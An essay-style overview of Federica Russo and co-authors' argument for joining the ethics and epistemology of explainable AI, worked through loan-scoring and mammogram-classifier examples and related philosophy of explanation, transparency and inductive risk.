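# Federica Russo on explainable AI and what explanations of AI systems must do

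## Explainable AI and the question Russo and her co-authors asked

Explainable AI (XAI) is research on making the behaviour or outputs of AI systems understandable to people. For example, a loan applicant may want to know why a bank turned her down after a model gave her application a low score. Federica Russo, a philosopher of science and technology at Utrecht University, wrote *Connecting ethics and epistemology of AI* (2024) with Eric Schliesser and Jean Wagemans. They argue that researchers usually split this question in two, with some studying how the system reaches its results and others studying whether it treats people justly. They propose a framework for asking both questions together at every stage of a system's life, and for letting non-experts ask them too.

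### The refused loan

Suppose the bank's model is a simple scorecard. Every applicant starts with 27 points. The model adds one point for each 1,000 of yearly income and two for each year in the present job, and subtracts eight for each missed payment on record. The bank lends to applicants who score 60 or more. An applicant who earns 34,000, has held her job for two years and once missed a payment scores 27 + 34 + 4 − 8 = 57, so the bank refuses her.

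Her "why?" could mean several things. If she is asking how the model computed the score, the sum above is a complete answer. If she is asking whether the score is right, the sum doesn't help. To check whether people with 57 points fail to repay as often as it assumes, the bank would need repayment records, and it may have few for people like her because it never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. She may also be asking whether the refusal is fair. Perhaps she missed the payment while she was in hospital. Perhaps she has only two years in her job because she had been looking after a sick parent, in which case the points for job tenure count against carers generally. Answering one of these questions does not settle the others, since a scorecard that anyone can check by hand may still be badly wrong about who repays, or may be accurate but penalise people for things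 a decent lender would overlook.

Epistemology is the study of knowledge and of what justifies belief. Applied to AI, it covers what people can know about a system and what justifies believing its output, including how the model computed the score and whether the score is right. Ethics covers how the system affects people, including fairness, harm and responsibility, so whether the refusal was fair is an ethical question.

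If the bank replaces the scorecard with a neural network, a model that calculates the score using a very large number of numerical settings that a computer has adjusted to fit past data, nobody can answer the applicant with a four-term sum any more. A system is opaque to a person who cannot inspect or follow its workings, and transparent to a person who can do both. Even the scorecard is opaque to the applicant if the bank keeps it secret, though it is transparent to the bank's analyst, who can read it.

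Pozzi and Durán (2024), in *From ethics to epistemology and back again*, describe a similar real case in the United States, where programs predict how likely a patient is to misuse opioids. Doctors are expected to act on the scores every day, but like their patients, they have no insight into how the algorithm separates high risk from low. They therefore cannot tell whether a particular patient's high score reflects a real risk of misuse or a correlation that has little to do with drug use.

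One response is to build models simple enough to follow. Another is to produce a post hoc explanation, which is an account of a model's output made after the model is built, usually with a second method. Two kinds of post hoc explanation are easy to show on the scorecard.

A feature-weight explanation assigns each input a share of the result. Suppose the average applicant earns 40,000, has four years in the job and has never missed a payment, and so scores 75 points. The refused applicant scores 18 points less: eight because of the missed payment, six because of her income and four because of her short time in the job. On a scorecard, these shares can be calculated by subtraction. For a neural network, a second program has to estimate them, for instance by varying the inputs and recording how the score changes, and the estimate can be inaccurate.

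A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the inputs that would have changed the outcome. For example, the bank would have accepted her with 3,000 more in income, since 37,000 would have brought her to exactly 60. A clean payment record would also have been enough, bringing her to 65, as would two more years in the job, bringing her to 61. Whoever writes the explanation chooses which of these true statements she reads, and the choice matters if she can dispute a missed payment but cannot raise her salary.

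She can't tell from either explanation whether eight points is a sensible or fair penalty for a missed payment, but both sound reasonable, which carries its own risk. *Developing a method to make AI explainable to humans* (2024), the University of Amsterdam's announcement of a project by Giovanni Cinà and Sandro Pezzelle, warns that people readily accept what makes sense to them and so come to trust systems that do not deserve it. The university's project summary, *HUE*, attributes this to confirmation bias, since a few explanations that match what people already believe can be enough to persuade them that a machine is trustworthy. This is the motivation for a small grant, not an experimental result, but it fits the loan case well. People expect a missed payment to count against a borrower, so an explanation that mentions one will probably satisfy the loan officer, whatever else is going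 on inside the model.

### Two literatures

Russo and her co-authors begin with how scholars have divided up the study of AI. People who want fair AI often hope to achieve it by making opaque systems understandable. Yet as Russo and her colleagues see it, transparency and explainability are treated as topics for technical research and philosophy of science, while fairness is left to ethics, so the ethics and the epistemology of AI are "largely disconnected". In the bank's case, engineers and philosophers of science would study how the score is produced and how far to rely on it, ethicists would study whether the refusal is just, and each group could finish its work without consulting the other.

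Russo and her co-authors start from the observation that people connect fairness with understanding. They seem to object to a division of labour in which the job of understanding goes to specialists who do not usually treat fairness as part of it.

Mussgnug, Leonelli and Vallor, writing about AI in scientific research, also find that discussions of its ethical and epistemic dimensions tend to take place in separate branches of philosophy. The organisers of a workshop at TU Delft observe that opacity has been central to the epistemological debate but marginal in ethical studies, while ethicists have given considerable attention to responsibility, fairness and privacy. They cite the article by Russo and her co-authors as one of the existing efforts to bring the two sides together, and think more work is needed.

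Pozzi and Durán, philosophers at Delft, share the goal but identify a narrower gap in the literature. They say plenty of work already moves from epistemology to ethics. Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens, for example, start from what doctors cannot know about a machine-learning system and go on to discuss paternalism and informed consent. Pozzi and Durán see a lack of work in the other direction, on how ethical considerations bear on what anyone should believe about a system.

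Pozzi and Durán's main example is a much-cited 2016 survey in which Brent Mittelstadt and colleagues sorted concerns about algorithms into six types. Three concern evidence, which may be inconclusive, inscrutable or misguided. Two are normative and concern unfair outcomes and the way algorithms transform things like privacy and personal autonomy. The sixth, traceability, doesn't belong wholly to either group. Pozzi and Durán point out that in this survey bad evidence leads to ethical problems, but ethical problems never lead anyone to re-examine the evidence. According to the survey, an ethical evaluation of unfair outcomes may even consider the action alone. They call this pattern the informativeness account, because epistemology informs ethics but not the reverse.

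In the loan case, the familiar argument is that the model is opaque, so the applicant cannot contest her score, so the refusal wrongs her. The reverse argument would be that because a wrongful refusal harms her so much, the bank needs better evidence before it may rely on the score at all. Pozzi and Durán seem right that the first kind of argument is common and the second rare, but this makes "largely disconnected" somewhat too strong a description of the literature. The weaker claim that the connection runs mostly one way still holds, though it comes from specialists who want the two fields joined, and a systematic count of publications might show a less clear pattern.

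### The authors and their article

Russo came to AI from other subjects. She studied philosophy at Padua and took her doctorate at Louvain in 2005. Much of her writing is about how researchers in the social and health sciences establish that one thing causes another, and what counts as evidence for this. She wrote *Causality: Philosophical Theory Meets Scientific Practice* (2014) with Phyllis Illari. In her latest monograph, *Techno-Scientific Practices* (2022), she asks what epistemology science needs once technology does part of the work, and she looks mainly at how people and their instruments produce knowledge. According to her Utrecht University staff page, *Prof. dr. F. (Federica) Russo*, she holds the Westerdijk Chair at the Freudenthal Institute and is full professor in Philosophy and Ethics of Techno-Science. The university says she has held the chair since 2023, so the work on XAI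 dates from her earlier years in Amsterdam.

Russo has published very little on XAI. Utrecht University's list of her work from 2009 to 2024 has some sixty items, and only one, a nineteen-page article with Schliesser and Wagemans, is about making AI systems understandable. In a 2022 chapter, she, Wagemans and two others ask whether an AI can analyse arguments, but they treat AI as a tool rather than as something to be explained. In *A Network Approach to Public Trust in Generative AI*, McIntyre, Conover and Russo (2025) argue that public trust in systems that generate text and images depends on politicians, media organisations and universities as well as on the AI industry. The recent papers on her Utrecht University profile also include one on generative AI in education, but none on XAI. "Russo's view of explainable AI" therefore refers to the view she and her two co-authors set out in that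 one article.

Schliesser works in political science and philosophy, where scholars have long been interested in who holds authority and who is harmed by its mistakes. Wagemans works in argumentation theory, the study of how people support their claims and how others can test that support. His field's influence on the article is easier to see. When a bank's data scientist assures an applicant that the model is sound, the data scientist is making an argument from expert opinion, which holds that a claim is true because an expert says so. Argumentation theorists have developed standard "critical questions" to test whether such an argument holds in a given case, and Russo, Schliesser and Wagemans apply these questions to AI.

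The collaboration began with a grant for a project entitled "Towards an Epistemological and Ethical 'Explainable AI'". *Federica Russo receives RPA Human(e) AI Grant*, a news item from the University of Amsterdam's Institute for Logic, Language and Computation (ILLC), lists all three as recipients. The money came from a university programme on the social consequences of AI, and Russo's Utrecht page dates the award to 2021. On 10 February 2022 she was due to speak online on "Connecting the ethics and epistemology of AI", in a series that the ILLC advertised. A preprint with almost the same title followed in April. The journal *AI & Society* had accepted the paper by 9 December 2022, when Russo and her co-authors posted a revised version. *Connecting ethics and epistemology of AI* went online in January 2023, which is why many scholars cite it under that year, and appeared in the journal's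 August 2024 issue.

The abstract changed a good deal between April and December. In April, Russo and colleagues presented the paper largely through the theories it drew on. They named computational reliabilism, the philosopher Kathleen Creel's account of transparency, and argumentation theory. Computational reliabilism holds that belief in a computer's output is justified if the process that produced it is reliable, even if that process is opaque. To address harm to vulnerable groups, they used the literature on inductive risk, the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a claim, which makes the consequences of each kind of error relevant to how much evidence is enough. The only explicit change of focus was from trusting a system's output to trusting the process that leads to it. They mentioned non-experts as people who could use the resulting procedure.

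In the December abstract, Russo and colleagues replace all those theories with a "double shift of focus". They keep the move from output to process and add a move from assessment by experts to more inclusive assessment, in which non-experts take part. For the bank, the first move means asking who chose job tenure as an input, which past loans the developers used to set the points, and who checked the result, as well as whether 57 is the right number. The second means that the applicant, or a consumer group acting for her, can ask these questions too. Inclusive assessment had already been a feature of the tool, but the December abstract makes it half of the programme.

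Russo and her co-authors also made their standard stricter in the revision. Both versions describe an "epistemology-cum-ethics", their name for a framework that raises questions of knowledge and value together throughout the life of a system. The April version requires the people involved to consider values explicitly at each stage. The December version adds that every relevant actor must be able to inspect those values at any moment. A bank could meet the April standard by holding a meeting about how points for job tenure affect carers and then filing the minutes. To meet the December standard, it would also have to let the refused applicant see what the meeting decided, assuming she counts as a relevant actor, which seems hard to deny.

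In both abstracts, Russo and her co-authors call for a glass-box account of AI knowledge, one that opens the whole process to inspection, including its values. In the December version, they say more directly whose job this is, writing from the designers' point of view and asking how designers can build values in from the start. Both preprint records list "Explainability" and "Transparency" as keywords. The published article drops both and has "Glass-box AI", "Holistic Model Validation" and "Critical Questions" instead. The article grew out of a project on explainable AI, but by publication its subject was how to examine the making of an AI system, and explaining any single output was only one part of that.

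## How explaining a model relates to scientific explanation

People who ask for an explanation of an AI system may want any of several things explained. Suppose a neural network flags a woman's mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast, as showing dense tissue, a risk factor for breast cancer, and some months later her doctor finds a tumour in her breast. Someone could ask why she fell ill, which is a question about a phenomenon, to be answered in terms of her genes and the biology of her cells. They could also ask how the network sorts mammograms, which is a question about a model, or why it flagged her image, which is a question about one output.

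She could have a full answer to the last question and still know nothing about the cause of her illness. The network sorts images by density, and it would do so even if density had nothing to do with cancer. *Put it to the Test* (Boge and Mosig 2025) discusses a more famous case, AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins from their amino-acid sequences. Scientists had failed at this task for half a century, and AlphaFold2 mastered it without supplying the mechanism by which proteins fold.

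### Four accounts, applied to a network

Philosophers of science have debated what an explanation is since the late 1940s, when Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim published the first modern account. In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue that AI researchers don't need a new account, because four familiar ones apply to neural networks as they would to any scientific phenomenon. Their example is a breast density classifier from MIT and Massachusetts General Hospital. Its developers trained it on 41,479 mammograms and tested it on another 8,977. It agreed with expert radiologists on 77% of the test images when sorting them into four categories (fatty, scattered, heterogeneous and dense), and on 87% when sorting them only into dense and non-dense. In later use at the hospital, agreement rose to 90% and 94%. Suppose the woman's image went through this network.

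In a deductive-nomological explanation, what happened follows logically from at least one law and the particular facts of the case. For example, a steel bearing rolls across a table because someone has brought a magnet near it and magnetic fields attract ferrous metals. For the mammogram, Erasmus and colleagues would list the numbers that encode the image, the layout of the network and all its weights, or numerical settings. They would add the rule that the network assigns each image to the most probable category. If the arithmetic gives "dense" a probability of 0.61 and "heterogeneous" 0.26, it follows that the network classifies the image as dense.

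An inductive-statistical explanation infers an event, with some degree of probability, from a statistical law and the facts. A mutated BRCA1 gene makes breast cancer more likely, so if the woman carries one, that helps to explain her tumour. Erasmus and colleagues use this account to explain why the network is accurate, not why it classified her as it did. Details of the training procedure and training images make it probable that the network's classifications will be right.

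The other two accounts are causal. A causal-mechanical explanation traces the causal processes and interactions that lead to an event, as when two sound waves meet and cancel each other out. Here the processes would be the entry of the image and the operations of the network's 18 layers, and the interactions would be the signals passing between its nodes. A new mechanist explanation identifies the parts and activities that regularly produce a phenomenon, with no gaps between the starting conditions and the end. The parts are nodes and layers, the activity is signalling, and the sequence runs from the image to the classification. One could describe the same sequence in terms of electrical circuits, but Erasmus and colleagues see no reason to do so unless some feature of the classification depends on the hardware.

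Erasmus and colleagues accept that nobody could take in a deduction that runs through millions of weights, but they argue that the output is no less explainable. If an event follows from a law L and some facts, it also follows from those facts and a hundred smaller laws that together entail L. The longer deduction is harder to follow, but it is still a deduction, and they argue that the same holds for the other three accounts. Complexity instead reduces understanding, which requires an explanation and also depends on who is trying to understand it. An engineer may understand an explanation that a radiologist does not. On this view, the trade-off that AI researchers often describe between accuracy and explainability is really between accuracy and understandability.

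Erasmus and colleagues use "interpretation" to mean turning one explanation into another that people find easier to understand. One way is to explain fewer cases. A network that outputs the absolute value of any number computes h(x) = |x|, but the simpler f(x) = x is enough for someone interested only in positive numbers. Another way is to replace a network f with a simpler function g whose outputs stay close to those of f, for instance by keeping the squared difference (f(x) − g(x))² small across the inputs. Many post hoc explanations do both by approximating the network only around a single input. By this definition, a program that estimates how much a missed payment lowered a loan applicant's score produces an interpretation.

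### Whether the accounts fit

Páez rejects all four applications in *Axe the X in XAI*. He thinks the claim that opaque networks are scientifically explainable is trivial if it means only that something produced the output, and false if it means that someone can always give a true description of what produced it.

Páez's longest argument concerns the deductive-nomological account. Hempel required laws to be general and did not count a summary of finitely many particular facts as a law. Páez argues that a description of a trained network is such a summary, since it lists which node has which weight. He adds that nobody can make sense of the weights in terms of the original image, because the effect of one input depends on the others. For example, suppose a node outputs a + b − 10 when the result is positive, and zero otherwise. If b is 2, raising a from 3 to 6 leaves the output at zero, but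 if b is 8, the same increase raises the output from 1 to 4. Finally, he argues that nobody can verify the weights, since many different settings would make an equally accurate network.

This last argument seems to fail. Many settings might have fitted the training data equally well, but the hospital's engineers can still read the ones their model has. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, accepts that with the input and the weights, one could trace every response in a network, at least in a smaller one. The point about inputs is correct, but it shows that the explanation is hard to understand, which Erasmus and colleagues already grant. The remaining issue is generality, on which Páez's remarks conflict. Early in the chapter he calls models "akin to a law of nature" because they cover infinitely many pairs of inputs and outputs, but later he finds nothing general in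 them. The density classifier gives an output for any mammogram, so it is more than a list of past cases, but the regularity it provides is about the classifier rather than breast tissue.

Páez's argument about the inductive-statistical account is stronger. Hempel meant the account for individual events, but Erasmus and colleagues apply it to an accuracy rate. If the woman asks why the network flagged her image, telling her that such networks are usually right doesn't answer her question.

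Páez objects to the two causal accounts, arguing that the signals in a network are numbers and that talk of causes is therefore only an analogy. Buijsman (2026), in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, agrees that these systems are abstract objects, since the same classifier can run on many computers and is not identical to the electrical events in any one of them. He thinks they can still be explained, because outputs depend on inputs, and the network depends on the data and training procedure that its developers chose. Face recognition systems, for example, were far less accurate for people with darker skin. Researchers traced this to training data that consisted mainly of light-skinned faces, and the gap shrank considerably once developers made the data more representative. Explaining the gap by the training data looks like a good explanation whether or not we call it causal, and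 it refers to how people made the system. Páez, too, thinks an account based on what would have happened under different conditions is more natural here than the four that Erasmus and colleagues chose.

The dispute has since spread to a fifth account, Philip Kitcher's, on which explaining means giving a unified treatment of many phenomena. Yunus Prasetya argued that complexity can make a network less explainable in this sense. Erasmus and Brunet replied, and Páez thinks their reply succeeds or fails along with the deductive-nomological case. Some researchers who study the insides of networks regard their work as a kind of natural science. According to *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), people grow neural networks instead of designing them, and so have to find out how they work by observing them, forming conjectures and trying to refute these.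 On this view, the work resembles science in its method, and the resemblance does not depend on any of the five accounts.

### Understanding and testing

Páez would rather speak of "understandable AI" than of "explanation". Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, likewise treats understanding as the fundamental concept. For Páez, a person understands a system if she can use what she knows about it, for example to predict what it would do with a different input, to repair it or even to game it. A radiologist who understands the density classifier should be able to predict which of tomorrow's images it will flag. The aids that help her do this need not be strictly true. Páez favours surrogate models, simple sets of rules or decision trees that imitate the complex model closely enough for the purpose at hand.

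An advantage of this view is that researchers can test it on people. Páez cites an experiment by van der Waa and colleagues (2021), who asked participants to identify the factor behind a system's advice and to predict its advice in new situations. Participants who saw only counterfactual explanations did no better at either task than those who saw no explanation. Those who saw rules were better at identifying the factor but not at predicting new advice. Páez takes this as evidence against counterfactuals. But the experiment gives only limited support to his own preference for rules, since prediction is the harder test of whether someone understands how the system works.

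Successful use can also mislead. Suppose the hospital sends most high-risk patients to its older scanner. A radiologist might predict the network's outputs quite well from the scanner alone, even though the network responds only to tissue. Her rule would stop working if the hospital changed its scheduling. Boge and Mosig give a similar historical case. The British navy introduced a daily ration of lemons against scurvy in 1797, after James Lind had shown that they worked. For more than a century, the remedy sometimes failed and no one knew why. It failed, for instance, when people boiled the juice, kept it in copper or replaced the lemons with West Indian limes. The discovery of vitamin C explained these failures and led to a cheap synthetic treatment.

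Boge and Mosig therefore demand that explanations drawn from XAI methods make predictions that could turn out wrong. For example, a heatmap, which shows the parts of an image that most affected the output, might highlight one corner of the woman's mammogram. The network might be responding to tissue there or to a mark the scanner leaves, and the heatmap fits both hypotheses. An engineer could test them by erasing the mark and running the image again. The classification should change if the network is responding to the mark and stay the same if it is responding to tissue.

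To make this precise, Boge and Mosig adopt a measure by the philosophers Jonah Schupbach and Jan Sprenger of how well a hypothesis H explains a new piece of evidence E. Leaving out the background evidence, it is

power = [P(H given E) − P(H given not-E)] / [P(H given E) + P(H given not-E)].

A value of 1 means that H explains E perfectly, 0 that H is irrelevant to E, and −1 that H would perfectly explain E's absence. Suppose the two hypotheses about the corner are the only candidates and are equally likely at first. Suppose also that the classification has a 0.9 probability of staying the same if the network responds to tissue, and 0.1 if it responds to the mark. The tissue hypothesis then has a probability of 0.9 if the classification stays the same and 0.1 if it changes. Its power to explain an unchanged classification is therefore (0.9 − 0.1) / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.8, while that of the mark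 hypothesis is −0.8.

The same standard applies when researchers use XAI to study the disease. If heatmaps from a tumour-detecting network repeatedly highlighted a tissue pattern that nobody had connected with cancer, biologists might form a hypothesis about how tumours develop. Boge and Mosig count this as XAI in a broad sense, because researchers are using it to study the world rather than the model. They insist that researchers check such hypotheses against evidence beyond the original data. The usual test of a network is weaker. The density classifier's test images came from the same collection as its training images, so a network that relied on some quirk of that collection could still have passed.

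### Three kinds of transparency

To analyse opacity, Creel asks which part of a computer system someone needs to see. She distinguishes knowledge of the algorithm, of the code that implements it, and of a particular run of that code on particular hardware and data.

Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules by which a system turns inputs into outputs. The density classifier's developers know the algorithm used to train the network, but not the one the network learned, or at least not in a form that would let them state what makes an image count as dense. If they could state this, doctors could check whether the criterion concerns tissue or scanner marks. The doctors still wouldn't know whether the code was free of errors, or whether the woman's image had reached the network intact.

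Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm. With it, programmers could discover that a ready-made function rescales mammograms in a way they did not expect. Such errors can survive in software that whole disciplines rely on. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a cosmology project, found coding errors only when they ran the same model in two standard packages and compared the results. But in a large network, an engineer may be able to follow each calculation and still not see why the calculations together identify dense tissue.

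Run transparency is knowledge of what happened when a program ran on one occasion, including the hardware and data it used. It could show that a fault had corrupted the woman's image file. In Creel's own example, cosmic rays flip bits in balloon-borne telescopes, and studying the algorithm or the code would not reveal the error. She also includes problems with how people collected the data. For example, courts have used risk scores based partly on prior arrests to decide on bond and sentences. Where police arrest some racial groups more readily for the same offences, the scores reflect that bias. However, the hospital could not work out from a complete record of one run how the network will handle the next patient's image.

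Creel argues that a system can have one of these kinds of transparency without the others, and that one may be enough for a given purpose. Russo and colleagues base their shift from output to process partly on her account in their April preprint. Her division suits that shift because a fault in the process may lie in the algorithm, the code or the data. But Creel deliberately considers only the opacity that troubles skilled builders and users, and sets aside opacity caused by secrecy or lack of training. Her analysis therefore leaves out the woman with the mammogram, who cannot read code, though Russo and her co-authors mean to include people like her. None of the three kinds of transparency guarantees that the woman could inspect the values behind the system, either.

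### Instruments and the production of knowledge

Russo's interest in process goes back to work that was not about AI. In the Center for Cyber-Social Dynamics Podcast's *Exploring the Future of Human-AI Partnerships in Knowledge Production with Federica Russo*, she describes working between philosophers of science, who discussed theories, experiments and explanations but largely ignored instruments, and philosophers of technology, who discussed instruments without connecting them to those topics. In *Techno-Scientific Practices*, she tries to connect the two fields. She argues that instruments do more than sharpen our senses or mediate between us and the world, because people and instruments produce knowledge together. She calls this *poiesis*, the Greek word for making, and extends the term from making artefacts to making knowledge.

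One of Russo's examples is molecular epidemiology, in which researchers measure exposure to harmful substances, and the diseases that follow, at the molecular level. They need their instruments both to generate the data and to analyse it. Russo concludes that the technology helps create part of what they study, rather than simply showing them more of it.

Her description fits the mammogram well, though the example is not hers. "Dense" tissue is tissue that looks white on an X-ray, so there is nothing to classify until a machine has produced an image. The four categories come from a standard reporting scheme, and the developers measured the network's success by how often it agreed with radiologists. Even a complete list of weights would leave out the X-ray machine, the scheme and the radiologists, which all helped determine what counts as a correct classification of the woman's image.

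Russo herself draws some of the links to AI. She says in the podcast that she did not develop *poiesis* with AI in mind, but has since found it useful for thinking about how human and artificial agents interact. She also applies it to the debate about how much autonomy algorithms are acquiring. She disagrees with those who say little can be done, because people design these algorithms and can decide how much autonomy to give them. In her view, this makes people responsible both for what the systems lead others to believe and for what the systems do.

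The further step from instruments to XAI is an inference from her work. None of this is a theory of explanation, and someone who accepts it could agree with either Erasmus and colleagues or Páez. But it does affect where one looks for an explanation. If the network flags far more images from one clinic than from others, the reason may be the clinic's X-ray machine or the way its staff position patients, which an engineer who examined only the network would miss.

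## Whether transparency is an epistemic or an ethical requirement

A bank could open its lending model to inspection to find out whether the scores are right, which is an epistemic reason, or because it owes an honest account to the people it turns away, which is an ethical one. Russo and colleagues give the two reasons equal weight, and they think that anyone who takes the first seriously will be led to the second. The following four steps are a reconstruction of their reasoning, not their own wording:

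1. Trust in an AI system's output should rest on the process that led to it.
2. That process runs from design to use, and people make value choices along the way.
3. A full check of the process must therefore examine those value choices.
4. So ethical assessment belongs at every stage.

If this is right, the bank cannot first establish that its model is trustworthy and then hand it to an ethicist, because establishing trustworthiness requires settling some ethical questions.

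### Trusting a process without seeing inside the model

A system's good record is not always enough to justify believing its output. In *AI, Decisions, and the Reasons to Believe*, Babushkina, a philosopher at the University of Twente, imagines someone deciding whether to adopt an animal she cannot see. A classifier with a high success rate tells her it is probably a dog. She doesn't know that every wolf in the training pictures stood in snow, and that the network recognises wolves by the snow. The success rate is accurate only for pictures composed like the training ones. She would need to know something about how the developers made the system to discover this.

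Russo and her co-authors build on computational reliabilism in their April preprint, and the theory seems to support the move from output to process. Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, gives its latest version and contrasts it with justification by transparency, in which a person is justified in believing an output if she has been shown the path the algorithm took to reach it and has reason to think it really took that path. For example, researchers used a system called BenevolentAI to search biomedical data for existing drugs that might treat COVID-19, and it identified baricitinib, an arthritis drug. A defender of transparency would point to the system's map of relations between drugs, genes and diseases, which shows baricitinib blocking a protein involved in the virus's entry into cells.

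Computational reliabilism instead requires that a system be reliable, meaning that its outputs are true or scientifically valid most of the time. Durán holds that people can recognise such a system by three kinds of "reliability indicators" outside the algorithm. These concern the algorithm's technical performance, the scientific practice around it, and the social processes by which a research community comes to regard a method as reliable. None requires tracing how the algorithm computed a particular output.

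Durán illustrates the difference with a network that the computer scientists Wu and Zhang trained in 2016 to sort ID photos into "criminal" and "non-criminal". Of their more than 1,850 photos, about 1,120 showed people without convictions, and the rest showed people who had been convicted or were wanted by police. The network's area under the ROC curve was 0.954, which means that, given a random photo from each group, it would rank the "criminal" one higher about 95% of the time. Durán takes the figure to mean that the network classified about 95% of faces correctly. When Wu and Zhang retrained it on randomly assigned labels, accuracy fell to 48%, so the original result did not come from memorising noise.

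According to Durán, transparency might justify believing the network about a given suspect, since one could show how it got from the distance between his eyes and the curve of his mouth to "criminal". Under computational reliabilism, the network would count as unreliable despite its high accuracy. He argues that accuracy is not enough, because Ptolemy's model of the planets also predicted well, and because developers can raise accuracy by selecting data and adjusting settings. He offers the case as an illustration, not as proof that his theory is better. A defender of transparency could reply that most people would stop believing the network once they learned that it relied on the curve of a mouth. But the case does show that a result can be worthless even when the network scores well and its calculation can be traced.

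Russo and her co-authors take from computational reliabilism the idea that justification comes from the process. They also want a glass box, whereas Durán argues that justification does not depend on opening the algorithm. The two positions are compatible if "process" means the work of specifying, coding, using and maintaining a system, which is what many of Durán's indicators concern. The bank could keep full records of that work without anyone examining the model's million weights.

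But someone must be able to see those records. A loan officer who knows nothing about how the bank built its model can't tell whether the indicators are present. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, argue that if computational reliabilism is to guide action, a responsible person needs justification available from her own point of view. They add that this typically requires institutions to divide up the work of checking. So the officer needs some reason to think that competent people have audited the model, though she doesn't have to audit it herself.

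People can also trust some outputs without looking at the process at all. Robbins (2025), in *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, calls an output verifiable if there is an independent way to check it. For example, a biopsy will show whether a network was right to classify a mole as cancerous. But no test will show whether a network picked the best candidate for a job, because someone it passed over might have done better. Even the mole's classification is verifiable only if somebody orders the biopsy, which a doctor may not do when the network classifies the mole as benign. Loan decisions are a mixed case, since only accepted applicants get the chance to repay. The claim that trust should rest on the process is therefore too broad, but it holds for refused applicants, who have little else to go on.

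### The cost of each error

The second step is that the process contains value choices, and the main argument for it comes from the literature on inductive risk. The Prindle Institute, an ethics centre, gives the example of a test for hazardous chemicals that is right only 80% of the time. People will want more evidence before relying on the test, because a mistake could hurt someone, and the institute thinks AI developers should be just as careful.

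Suppose the bank has 1,000 applicants and is choosing between two thresholds. Threshold A rejects 80 people who would have repaid and accepts 40 who default. Threshold B, which is stricter, rejects 160 who would have repaid and accepts 20 who default. To compare them, the bank has to decide how many wrongful rejections are as bad as one default.

| | Wrongful rejections | Defaults | Total cost if a default counts 3 times | Total cost if a default counts 5 times |
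|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold A | 80 | 40 | 200 | 280 |
| Threshold B | 160 | 20 | 220 | 260 |

A is better at a multiple of three, and B is better at five. At four they are equally good, since both cost 240. More repayment data would make the error counts more precise but would not determine which multiple the bank should use. The bank also cannot avoid the choice by picking the more accurate threshold. A is more accurate, with 120 errors to B's 180, but choosing it for that reason treats a default and a wrongful rejection as equally bad.

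The applicant who scored 57 would learn none of this from a feature-weight or counterfactual explanation, since both take the cut-off of 60 as given. She might well dispute the multiple used to set it, because the bank loses money on a default, while she is the one harmed by a wrongful rejection.

Some philosophers have tried to keep such judgements out of science. Richard Jeffrey argued in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and let others decide how to act on them. The bank's developers could likewise estimate each applicant's chance of default and leave the threshold to the managers. However, the managers' decision is still part of the process that Russo and her co-authors want to make transparent. The developers also make choices before they can estimate anything, such as whether a payment three months late counts as a default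 and what to assume about past applicants whom the bank refused.

In *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, Sullivan argues that non-epistemic values affect how much opacity hinders scientists who use machine learning to explain and understand phenomena. Where the inductive risk is greater, the scientists must meet higher standards in validating the model against the world, and they also need more transparency about the model itself. If she is right, transparency can be an epistemic requirement whose strength depends partly on ethics, and there is a limit to how far one can follow Durán in doing without it.

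### Examining values and judging them

Suppose an auditor finds that the bank counts a default as five times as bad as a wrongful rejection, and she confirms that the software applies this multiple correctly. She has examined a value choice, as the third step requires, without asking whether five is defensible. A check like hers doesn't show that ethical assessment belongs in the process, so the argument needs further support for that conclusion.

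Schmidt and Blatt argue that we can assess the reliability of a process for forming beliefs with a computer only by considering the people involved and the ethical stakes. This gives a reason why the auditor cannot complete even her own job without a view on the ethics. Suppose the bank tested its model on only 50 past loans to people who had taken time off to care for a relative. Whether 50 is enough depends on how bad it would be to wrongly refuse such people a loan. The auditor could still say that the model is reliable enough if the bank has its priorities right, but someone would have to judge those priorities before the bank acted on her report.

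Babushkina describes the proposal by Russo and her co-authors as an applied framework for designing and auditing systems. She wants a more fundamental theory in which the moral norms for using AI depend on the epistemic norms for its outputs. In the auditor's case, however, the dependence seems to run both ways, which favours treating the two kinds of norm as equals. The auditor needs evidence to find out whom the model harms, and she needs to know how serious the harm is to decide how much evidence to collect.

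Russo and colleagues list "Holistic Model Validation" among the keywords of the published article. Validation usually means testing a model's outputs against cases with known answers. In a holistic validation, the bank would examine the whole process, from design and implementation to use and assessment, and consider non-epistemic values such as fairness as well as epistemic ones such as accuracy. It would count errors, but also ask how the developers defined a default, who chose the threshold, and whether loan officers ever overrule the score.

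The bank would also have to decide whose errors to count separately. In the April preprint, Russo and colleagues highlight harm to "intersectionally vulnerable populations", people disadvantaged in more than one way at once. Checks that compare one characteristic at a time can miss this harm. Suppose the 1,000 applicants include 100 migrant women, 300 migrant men, 300 non-migrant women and 300 non-migrant men, and that threshold A wrongly rejects 20, 12, 12 and 36 of them respectively. The bank then wrongly rejects 8% of women and 8% of men, and 8% of migrants and 8% of non-migrants. An auditor who compared only these groups would find nothing wrong, although the rate for migrant women is 20%. To discover this, she would have to think beforehand that the combination of gender and migrant status matters.

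This approach contrasts with that of the computer scientists Michael Kearns and Aaron Roth, who treat fairness and accuracy as a trade-off in their book *The Ethical Algorithm*. They define fairness mathematically, so that a developer can measure it and look for the models that best combine the two. For example, one model might classify 88% of applicants correctly but wrongly reject carers at a rate 10 percentage points above everyone else's. Another might classify 86% correctly with a gap of 4 points. A third, with 85% and a gap of 6, is worse than the second on both counts, so the developer can discard it. People have to choose between the other two, because how much accuracy a smaller gap is worth cannot be determined mathematically.

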